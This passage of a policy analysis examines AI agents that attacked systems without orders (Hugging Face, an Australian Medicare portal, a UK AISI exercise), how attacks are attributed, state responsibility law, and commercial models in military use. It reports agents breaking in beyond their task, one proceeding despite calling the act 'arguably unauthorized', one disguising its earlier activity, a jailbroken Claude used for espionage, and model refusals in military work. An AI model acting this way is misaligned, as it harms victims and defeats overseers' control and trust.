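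Schelling's advice for an accident was to tell the other side quickly and ask it to sit still. A host state cannot do this if the developer has not noticed the attack, or has noticed and kept quiet. An honest denial by the host state might even make matters worse. Suppose a Chinese ministry finds an American agent on its servers, and Beijing asks Washington whether the United States is responsible. American officials check with their military and intelligence agencies and truthfully answer no. Two months later, an American company announces that the agent was its own. Chinese officials would then have good reason to think Washington had lied, and would be less likely to believe its next denial.

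Delay is most dangerous between the victim's discovery of an attack and the developer's explanation. The Australians did not know about the Medicare break-in, so for almost three months suspicion could not grow. Hugging Face waited a much shorter time, but it knew that somebody had attacked it and could not say who. That dangerous period lasted at least four days, counting from Hugging Face's public announcement. It would have lasted 83 days in the Australian case if Services Australia had found the test file on the day the agent left it.

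Borghard and Lonergan argue that slow attribution gives governments time to cool down, which counts against this concern. They are probably right in peacetime, especially when the damage is as slight as it was in Australia. But a week without an explanation is much more dangerous if the intruder is in a military network and both sides' forces are on alert.

OpenAI's executives have differed on how soon to disclose an incident. In September Altman wrote that the company was trying to balance transparency against "gaining a clear understanding" of what had happened. On October 6 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information." Kwon's rule is better for preventing escalation. A warning that proves wrong could cause embarrassment or needless alarm, but a victim that has heard nothing has to come up with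 its own explanation for the attack.

### How often agents leave their assigned task

AISI's live-internet exercise gives a first rough rate of unsanctioned action by AI agents, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3 per cent). The five other models took none in their combined 44 runs.

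These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs influenced one another. One agent posted public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained line of activity. If that first agent had behaved differently, the count for Mythos 5 might have been much lower.

A tester could instead run agents in a fully simulated environment, where an attack cannot reach a real target. If a new model completed an attack outside its task in 30 per cent of runs and an older model did so in 6 per cent (both figures are invented), the comparison would be hard to interpret.

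The newer model would have completed unrequested attacks five times as often. But the number of completed attacks depends on both a model's willingness to attack and its skill, so the older model might have tried just as often and failed more. The distinction matters little to a potential victim, since a skilled agent that rarely attempts such attacks can do as much harm as an unskilled one that attempts them often. It does matter to a developer, which would need to know whether to change the model's behaviour or contain it more securely.

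AISI's exercise does not show how often the public versions of these models would attack anyone, because AISI had removed the filters that public users face. A simulation also would not prove what a model would do if it believed its surroundings were real, because a model that suspects a test might attack more readily or behave unusually well. Even when AISI ran the agents on the live internet, it could not determine when they understood that their targets were real people.

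The difficulty of the tasks may also have inflated the rates. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. AISI worded some prompts so badly that the agent wrongly inferred it had to go beyond the task to succeed. However, some agents in the British exercise went out of scope even with the correct instructions. The Medicare agent had an ordinary research question, and Transluce said the tasks it examined had nothing to do with hacking. Tests that use only hacking exercises would miss such cases.

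A low rate could still produce many incidents. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a developer carried out five billion runs and one in 100 million ended in a break-in, there would be 50 break-ins. Most would presumably hit nothing of military value. The share that would reach a rival power's sensitive systems matters most for escalation, but no published test measures it.

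### Rogue agents or human choices

News reports and politicians often call these agents "rogue". Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who co-chairs the AI caucus, described the activity on US government sites as "another example of a loss of human control." OpenAI prefers the term "misalignment", meaning behaviour that a system's developers did not intend or authorise. The company also describes the Hugging Face attack as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed."

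One objection to the word is that it suggests a rebellion. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). It was pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it. This is a fair description of the motive, but it would do little to reassure a government whose network the agent had entered.

A stronger objection is that people created the conditions for these attacks. OpenAI had lowered the safeguards for its test. It had also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The state attorneys general argued that OpenAI was on notice, and cited reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour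 "to some degree". It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it thought models with alignment training did not need such instructions.

But human choices do not explain everything the agents did. One OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but continued anyway. When someone publicly challenged code that an agent had submitted in the British exercise, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told either agent to ignore such a doubt or hide what it had done. A METR and Redwood investigator, writing in Planned Obsolescence in a personal capacity, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

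Calling the agent "rogue" is therefore accurate in that it chose the target itself, but misleading because it obscures the company's decision to accept the risk. In a crisis, a government that told a rival "our company's agent went rogue" would be asking it to treat the attack as bad luck. The rival could reply that an American company had built the agent, removed its safeguards and ignored the alarms. The rival would more easily believe an account that admitted those choices and explained why none of them was an order to attack.

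### No known attack on a rival government

No developer's agents are publicly known, at least from English-language reporting, to have attacked a Chinese or Russian government system without orders. The known government victims are the United States, which is OpenAI's host state, and Australia, an American ally. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because victims can miss an intrusion, as Australia did, and Beijing or Moscow might investigate one quietly. OpenAI is also still reviewing its agents' activity as far back as November 2025.

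The pattern may partly reflect the questions agents are asked. OpenAI explained that its models often turn to government websites as authoritative sources of public information. An agent asked about Australian health spending goes to Australian sites. Agents asked about Chinese trade or Russian oil output would presumably go to Chinese and Russian sites, and some might react to being denied access as the Medicare agent did.

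Australia's response was angry but peaceful, and directed at OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to Altman and expressed "extreme concern", particularly about how long the company had taken to notify the authorities. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, took over the investigation. The government set up a task force and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. At the October hearing in Sydney, Kwon apologised, said OpenAI would now notify victims immediately, and supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

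Much of this depended on good relations. Albanese could take his complaint straight to OpenAI's chief executive. His government wanted American AI companies to invest in Australia, and had little reason to suspect that the US government was using one of them to spy on Australian health statistics. Australian officials were more worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

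China would have far less reason to accept the company's account. Its investigators would want to know whether American intelligence had used the agent, or had learned from OpenAI what the agent had found. They would probably not believe OpenAI's answer to either question, and the company might hesitate to give a rival state the logs that could support its story. Even the first warning might fail, because an unexpected email from an American company describing a weakness in a ministry's server would look a lot like the start of another attack.

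## Deciding who was behind an attack and who answers for it

Attribution means deciding who carried out an attack and who is responsible for it. Investigators work out which machine acted and who, if anyone, directed it. Governments then decide, on both legal and political grounds, which state answers for the attack. These two findings can differ. In the British AI Security Institute's exercise, a government ran the agents but did not order their attacks. Whether Britain answers for those attacks depends on rules that lawyers wrote with human beings in mind.

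### Clues to authorship

Investigators usually start with an attack's infrastructure, meaning the servers, domains and accounts it came from. This leads them to the last machine in a chain, whose owner may be another victim. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains behind QScan, a scanning platform, and QTRouter, a relay that attackers can route their traffic through. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) recounts that a contractor group had built both systems. The group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's armed forces and Ministry of State Security. By the time of the seizure, the group had operated for eight years.

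An agent acting without orders may also use infrastructure that nobody assigned to it. OpenAI's agents used accounts on four other services around the time they attacked Hugging Face, so a trace could have led investigators to the wrong company.

Tools have often been a better clue, because a group that writes its own malicious software tends to reuse it. AI agents reduce the need for such software. In July 2026 a programmer calling himself Autumn-27 published ARTEX, an AI attack framework that connects to a language model, breaks an attack into steps and picks a tool for each. By late November Microsoft had seen four Chinese groups and two linked to North Korea using ARTEX (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*). Criminals used it to break into the European Commission, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX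 cyberattack and leak unclassified data*. Autumn-27 has stopped releasing the code, but copies still circulate.

A tool is weaker evidence of who carried out an attack when more groups use it, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose investigators think an attack is equally likely to have come from a Chinese state group or someone else. If Chinese state groups use a certain tool in 40 per cent of their attacks and everyone else uses it in 2 per cent, finding it raises the probability that a Chinese state group was responsible to about 95 per cent. Once the tool is public and everyone else uses it in 20 per cent of attacks, finding it raises that probability only to about 67 per cent.

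The investigators' first suspicion then counts for more. If they were already 80 per cent sure that a Chinese group was responsible, finding the shared tool would make them 89 per cent sure, and most of that confidence would come from what they believed beforehand. Taiwan logged 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against its government networks in 2025, and Lee describes China's activity there as espionage on an industrial scale. A Taiwanese official who found a stray agent from an American company would have good reason to suspect China first.

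The skill an attack required also used to help investigators identify who was behind it, since few groups outside intelligence services could attack many well-defended targets at once. The FBI has warned that ARTEX lets people with limited technical skills carry out such attacks, according to Fakti.bg's *Chinese Hackers Suspected of Breaches at CIA and FBI*.

Motive is a poor guide to who was behind an attack when an AI agent has strayed from its task. In July 2026 an attacker ran up to eight agents against Taiwan for four days. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. An intelligence service might well choose those targets, but an unsupervised agent might also reach similar ones by following stolen passwords from one network to the next.

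Investigators also study the habits of human operators, such as their language and working hours, but AI leaves them less to study. In an example from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company's model Claude worked on an intrusion for one to four hours, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review and approve the work.

A developer can sometimes make up for these losses. If attackers use a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer may have a record of every instruction they gave it. The developer receives no such record if the attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. Dream, the Israeli firm that analysed the July attack on Taiwan, could not determine which model the attackers had used. Lee argues that the spread of Chinese models makes attacks harder to trace, partly because the models'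 developers do not report criminal use of their products. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after the groups began using DeepSeek and other open models.

Investigators can still attribute an attack when they know the group behind it well. In October 2026 Microsoft blamed a campaign of ARTEX attacks on Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group that it had tracked since 2021. Singh (2026) reports in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* that the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments, at 2,900 attempts a minute. ConnectWise, an American company whose backup service the group had compromised, accepted the attribution based on Microsoft's analysis and its own evidence. Microsoft did not blame Storm-0940 for earlier ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions and Japanese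 companies, according to The Tribune's *China-aligned hackers used AI tool to target over 2,250 cloud environments worldwide*. This was sensible, because the use of the same tool was not enough to connect the cases.

Microsoft published its findings a week after the last sign-in attempts that Singh describes. That is fast for attribution but slow compared with the attack. The group sometimes gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting an organisation, according to Greig (2026) in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. If an agent were new to investigators, they would have no five-year history to compare it with.

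### When a state is responsible in law

The usual legal starting point is the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat much of their content as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

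Article 4 makes a state responsible for what its organs do, such as its ministries and its army. Article 5 extends this to private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that runs a prison, when they act in that role. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even if the organ or body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Judges have disagreed about how much control this requires. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' violations of humanitarian law, because the evidence did not show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations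 occurred. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups. The International Court kept its stricter test in 2007.

Under Article 11, a state also answers for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in 1980, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The militants first acted on their own, but Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, which made it an act of the Iranian state.

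A state that passes all these tests may still have failed to stop an attack from its territory. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call this duty due diligence. France and the Netherlands consider it binding in cyberspace. The United States, Britain and Israel have said they do not see enough state practice to establish such a rule there. In 2015, a group of government experts at the UN included a version of it among voluntary norms. The group also cautioned that an attack's origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

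### An American agent in a Chinese ministry

Suppose an American developer asks an agent to research China's grain imports. A ministry's website blocks access to some of the data, so the agent breaks into the server and copies internal files, much as OpenAI's agent did in Australia.

The developer is a private company, so it is not a state organ under Article 4. Article 5 would not apply either, unless American law had empowered the company to carry out such intrusions for the government. The company might have a defence contract and let government testers examine its models, but Washington did far more for the contras, and that still did not amount to effective control. To satisfy the test, Beijing would need evidence that American officials had ordered or controlled this particular intrusion.

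Washington could still become responsible afterwards if it defended the intrusion as its own. If American intelligence officers quietly read the copied files, its responsibility would be less clear, because Article 11 requires a state to acknowledge the conduct as well as approve of it. A host government that wanted its denial to hold up would do better to refuse the files.

The state's legal position would be worse if government testers had been running the agent. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its staff's actions count as the state's even when they exceed their instructions. No court has decided how this applies to software that picks its own targets. The most natural reading is that an agent is equipment and its operator answers for what it does. On that reading, Britain would be more directly responsible for the attacks of July 2026 than the United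 States would be for those of OpenAI's agents.

A due diligence claim would depend on what American officials knew. They could hardly have stopped an intrusion that the developer had not yet noticed. Some lawyers argue that the duty also covers what a government should have known. That argument would be stronger against the United States because it now knows from the incidents of 2026 that its developers' agents sometimes attack outsiders. Even if the claim succeeded, the United States would answer only for its failure to act, not for the intrusion.

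China would also have to identify an obligation that the intrusion breached. International law has no general ban on espionage, and governments disagree about whether entering a foreign network without damaging it violates sovereignty. The United States would therefore probably not be legally responsible if no official had been involved.

Chinese officials would have trouble verifying that condition, because the evidence that distinguishes a private accident from a covert operation, such as contracts, internal messages and instructions to the agent, would be in the United States. They might also decide that a state that profits from powerful AI companies should be held politically responsible for what those companies do, whatever the law says.

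Governments have acted before on judgements about who was behind an attack. On July 13, 1914, an Austrian official sent to investigate the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand reported that he had found no proof of the Serbian government's complicity. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia 15 days later. The head of Serbian military intelligence had helped the assassins, apparently without his government's approval, which made it hard to classify the attack as either state or private action.

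The law limits how a victim state may respond. The victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the responsible state meet its obligations, but these must be proportionate and cannot involve military force. The International Law Commission warned that a state acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If Beijing took countermeasures and Washington turned out not to be responsible, China could itself be in breach, so a careful government would have a legal reason to wait.

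### Developers as accusers

Developers also accuse others of attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. The company had detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it while banning accounts and notifying victims and authorities.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators had deceived Claude by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude sometimes hindered them by exaggerating its findings or inventing login details.

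GTG-1002 differed from an attack that nobody ordered because people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and decided which data to take. If those people worked for a Chinese agency or on its instructions, China would be responsible for the campaign under Article 4 or Article 8, however much of the work Claude did.

The accusation is weakest in linking those people to the Chinese state. Anthropic described in detail what Claude did but did not explain how it knew who was behind the accounts. It also did not release indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other firms could look for in their own records. Qasim (2025) reports in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that several analysts raised this objection, although the company had expressed high confidence. The widely available tools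 the group used would not have identified it either.

Qasim writes that Beijing denied involvement, and cites a report in The Guardian that the Chinese embassy in Washington declined to comment. Beijing could be expected to deny the accusation whether or not it was true, so the denial is little help in judging the case.

Anthropic may well have had better evidence than it published. A developer can see its customers' accounts and instructions, which a victim cannot, and publishing its methods could help the next attacker avoid them. But Anthropic also has its own interests. It used the same report to argue that defenders need models like Claude, and American developers have a separate dispute with Chinese companies over distillation. If an American company accuses the Chinese government without showing its evidence, Chinese officials could easily dismiss the charge as commercially motivated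 or as coming from Washington.

A developer that confesses to an attack by its own AI agents is more believable in one respect, because confessing invites lawsuits and regulation. But a confession can also protect the developer's government from blame. If American intelligence had been responsible for the attack on the Chinese ministry, Washington would want Beijing to hear a company say that its agent had acted alone.

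### The ARTEX intrusions and tolerated espionage

A year later, on December 4, 2026, The New York Times reported, citing US officials, that China-linked hackers were suspected of using ARTEX to break into systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Some of these intrusions were already public. Hackers had taken data from an unclassified system that the CIA and other intelligence agencies used to analyse public information. An official told the Associated Press that the hackers had not reached classified information and that the problem had been resolved. The Agriculture Department reported disruption to systems that manage farm loans and aid.

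Investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive, according to *China-Linked Hackers Exploit AI to Breach US Government Agencies* (Pavithran, 2026). The FBI had issued an alert about ARTEX on November 13, but it did not publicly connect the tool to the government breaches or blame China for them. Two people familiar with the CIA breach had told the Times that early signs, including the use of ARTEX, pointed to China. Use of ARTEX was weak evidence by itself, since North Korean groups and criminals used it too. Fakti.bg reports that officials had since become more confident, but the public does not know what evidence made them so.

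China's embassy denied the allegation and called for new international rules. It said China cracks down on hacking and opposes "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China", according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

President Donald Trump sounded unconcerned, telling Fox News "We spy on China, they spy on us" and adding that he thought America did it better. Bennie Thompson, the leading Democrat on the House homeland security committee, was more worried. He described the news as "a call to action", but the action he wanted was to rebuild the American cyber defence agency.

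Trump's remark is good evidence that a president can hear of suspected Chinese intrusions at the CIA and FBI and treat them as normal. Lee found a similar attitude in Taiwan, where officials and executives mentioned the millions of daily intrusion attempts without alarm. If governments tolerate espionage, mistaking an accident for espionage is less dangerous than it sounds. Chinese officials who wrongly concluded that an American AI agent was spying might protest, expel a diplomat or quietly improve their security.

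But the reported losses were small, and one interview cannot show what the US government did in private. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that officials and specialists considered so many simultaneous intrusions unusual. A victim's tolerance also depends on its confidence that the intruder only wants information.

### Officials facing an attack of unknown origin

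RAND has tested how Americans might respond when the damage is far worse and nobody knows who attacked. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that was run four times, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

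In the first turn, participants learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted the rest of the country, and that similar attacks had occurred around the world. They had to recommend a response without any information about who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

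The four runs had 50 players in total, of whom 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run were officials, but only one of the 12 in the third was.

The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had acted on its own, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

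This makes a mistake harmful in either direction. If the United States mobilised against China over an AI accident, it would alienate the government whose help it most needed, and might prompt China to mobilise too. If it sought China's cooperation after a real Chinese attack, it could lose time to defend itself. The players also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government could take these measures while it investigated, although a rival might still see tighter protection of military communications as preparation for war.

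Players in all four runs worried about further attacks, and uncertainty about these made them favour more aggressive action. In other war games, described by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure whether a government was behind a cyberattack. The two findings are compatible, because fear of another attack can outweigh doubt about who launched the first.

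RAND's exercises are better evidence of which decisions depend on attribution than of what a president would decide, and they cannot establish how likely a misattribution is or how often it would lead to war. Nobody played the Chinese government, so no rival could misread an American move or offer help. Smith and colleagues did not randomly assign players to different suspects and compare their choices, and they changed the scenario slightly between runs. Their findings come from notes of the discussions, with no count of how many players favoured each option. The players also knew that no one would die if they were wrong, and they may have suspected an AI agent early because the exercise was about advanced AI.

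The American players had been attacked, whereas European officials played the host state in three exercises that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In each, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as a cabinet whose government had publicly backed and funded a developer. Criminals were using the developer's model for cyberattacks. The players could not independently assess the model and depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting that the government had supervised it badly. A foreign government that asked such a cabinet who was behind an attack would get an answer based on the developer's own account, from ministers with a political reason to accept it.

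## Commercial AI models in military and intelligence operations

The ministers in the European exercises only backed and funded a developer. The US government has gone further by putting commercial models into its own military systems. A rival therefore has less reason to treat the companies as bystanders, and the companies have some influence over what happens in a crisis.

### What armed forces get from developers

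By July 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models for unclassified work. It started with Google's Gemini and later added models from xAI and OpenAI.

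Much of that work is presumably drafting and summarising, which would not provoke a rival into conflict. Classified networks are more sensitive because they carry intelligence and war plans. Claude was already running on some of these networks before Anthropic and the department fell out, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters.

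*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a military command system that such models could become part of. A 2022 Pentagon strategy aims to connect sensors and commanders across all the services, with AI analysing the incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of its priorities is to include nuclear command, control and communications. A model in such a system could affect a nuclear crisis without any authority over weapons, for example by ranking a false report above a true one.

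Under Xi Jinping, China has made military-civil fusion a national strategy, encouraging civilian firms and universities to share technology with the armed forces. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. American officials therefore have grounds to suspect any Chinese developer of working for the state, although they cannot tell from the policy how much military work a given company does.

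An open-weight model ties its developer less closely to the militaries that use it. Chinese military researchers have built a tool on Llama, which the American company Meta released for download. They did not need Meta's help, and Meta could not have withdrawn the model from them.

### How a supplier could make a crisis worse

A developer that supplies an army may become a target. The laws of war allow an attack on a civilian object if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A company and its data centres could meet that test if its model helps to select targets, but probably not if the model only drafts emails. The enemy may be unable to tell which the model does. If the army shares servers with hospitals and banks, its government might interpret an attack on those servers as an attack on the whole economy.

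A government could lose some or all use of a commercial model at a critical moment because the developer objects to an operation, the service fails, or the model refuses a request. A commander who suddenly loses a source of analysis has to decide with worse information, and one who expects to lose it might act early, while it still works. If the model was speeding up an attack, however, losing it could give both governments more time.

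A rival state could mistake a company's decision for a signal from the company's home government. Suppose an American developer closes its Taipei office during a standoff over Taiwan because its insurer has raised the premium. Chinese officials who know that the company works on classified American networks might conclude that Washington has warned its contractors of a coming war. They would have less reason to think so if the company sold only to consumers.

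### Anthropic and the Department of War

In January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. They reportedly used Claude in the operation, but the reports do not establish whether they used it to help plan the raid or for routine tasks such as summarising documents.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were meanwhile negotiating over how the military could use Claude. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions, and the company refused.

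The department held that the law should set the limits on military operations and that a supplier should not add its own. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. Of the two restrictions, the one on weapons matters more for unintended escalation, because a weapon that selects the wrong target without human approval could start a fight that no commander ordered.

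At the end of February, within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks. It accepted their use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out using them for domestic mass surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It also said the models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved.

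These arrangements may make the service safer, but they also tie OpenAI more closely to the military. A few months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. If one of those agents had entered a Chinese ministry's server, Beijing would have known that some of the company's staff were working with the American armed forces.

On March 3 Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The designation allows the department to exclude a supplier from its contracts and to stop other contractors from using the supplier's products on department work. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

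In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two supply chain risk designations against Anthropic. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. The law behind the second designation covers the risk that "any person" might do so (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington relied on that broader wording to uphold the second designation by two votes to one.

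The majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the government's evidence. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it declined to answer, and the company had said that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals.

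The government also gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. That makes it less plausible that a company could switch off a commander's model during a battle. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The main remaining risk was that a model would refuse a request because of how its developer had trained it. Testing before a crisis can reduce that risk but cannot cover every request a commander might make.

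On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic was still excluded from the department's contracts in late November, even though the California judge's permanent injunction against the other designation remained in force.

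American officials have seen from the dispute that a developer may refuse their terms, and developers have seen that refusing can be expensive. Anthropic puts its lost business at billions of dollars. Chinese officials have seen an American company sue its own government and win one of its two cases. That is fairly good evidence that American developers do not simply carry out state policy, and in a US–China crisis it would make a claim that an agent had acted without orders somewhat easier to believe. But officials in Beijing may instead conclude that the developers still working with the Pentagon have accepted its conditions.

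### Starlink in Ukraine

A private company had already controlled an important capability in wartime. In February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Elon Musk's company SpaceX switched on its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine. Ukrainian units came to depend on it to communicate and fly drones.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Starlink did not work there, and Elon Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and he reportedly feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch the service off, but later corrected the account.

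Musk was trying to prevent escalation, but he was making a judgement that normally belongs to governments, with access to less intelligence than they had. Later events suggest he overestimated the danger. Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with sea drones that October. Russia suspended its part in a grain export agreement for a few days, but it did not use nuclear weapons then or after later attacks on the fleet.

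Russia's treatment of commercial satellite companies is also some evidence that military suppliers can become targets. In autumn 2022 a Russian diplomat warned at the United Nations that "quasi-civilian" satellites could be legitimate targets for retaliation. Russia had already attacked one such company about an hour before the invasion, when its hackers disabled modems on a network belonging to Viasat, an American firm that served Ukraine's military. The attack spread across Europe and cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Western governments publicly blamed Russia in May 2022, but none responded with force.

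The Viasat case supports the view that states can tolerate an attack on a company without escalating, even when it affects countries outside the war. But the damage was modest, and the affected governments had strong reasons to avoid fighting Russia. Restraint would be harder for them if an attack shut down a developer's models in thousands of hospitals and banks.

In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave the US government more say over a service that had depended largely on Musk's decisions. But the company's choices still mattered. In February 2026 it began blocking unregistered terminals in Ukraine, cutting off many that Russian troops had been using.

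AI models should be easier to replace than Starlink, which had no real equivalent in 2022. OpenAI offered the Pentagon an alternative to Claude almost at once. But removing a model from military systems takes much longer than signing a contract with a new supplier, so a crisis might be over before a replacement worked. According to Mondaq, the Pentagon's deadline for ending all its Anthropic-related activities is September 30, almost seven months after the designation.

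### Private firms in offensive cyber operations

A company that breaks into foreign networks on a government's behalf takes part in the operation, which goes further than supplying an army with a model. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, published in March 2026, moves towards that kind of role by promising incentives for private companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. It also says that the United States will rapidly adopt AI agents to expand network defence and disruption.

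The strategy is only a few pages long and does not define which kinds of disruption a company may carry out. Companies have for years asked courts for permission to seize the domains that hackers use, and these seizures seldom cause diplomatic disputes. Breaking into a server in China to delete an attacker's tools would be more likely to cause one. A strategy cannot change criminal law, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act still prohibits a company from entering another party's computer without authorisation. Companies would need new legislation or some form of government authority to break into such servers on their own.

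The ambiguity is dangerous even if no company ever carries out such an operation. Chinese investigators who found an American AI agent in a ministry's network could point to a White House document that encourages companies to disrupt adversaries and encourages government agencies to use AI agents. In the earlier illustration, the rival interpreted 30 per cent of intrusions into sensitive systems as acts of a state. If the strategy raised that share to 60 per cent and nothing else changed, the expected number of conflicts would double.

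China has used private contractors for years, including the group that built the QScan and QTRouter systems, so its officials may already assume that the United States does the same. If so, the strategy would change their beliefs less than the calculation implies, though it would still make an American denial harder to defend in public.

### Whether states should control developers more closely

The case for firmer state control rests on episodes like Musk's decision about Crimea. An elected government answers to voters and courts for a decision about war, and its rival at least knows whom to negotiate with. A company's chief executive might act from conscience or commercial interest, or on a poor understanding of the enemy. A government with real authority over its developers could also make them stop a runaway AI agent and hand over its logs.

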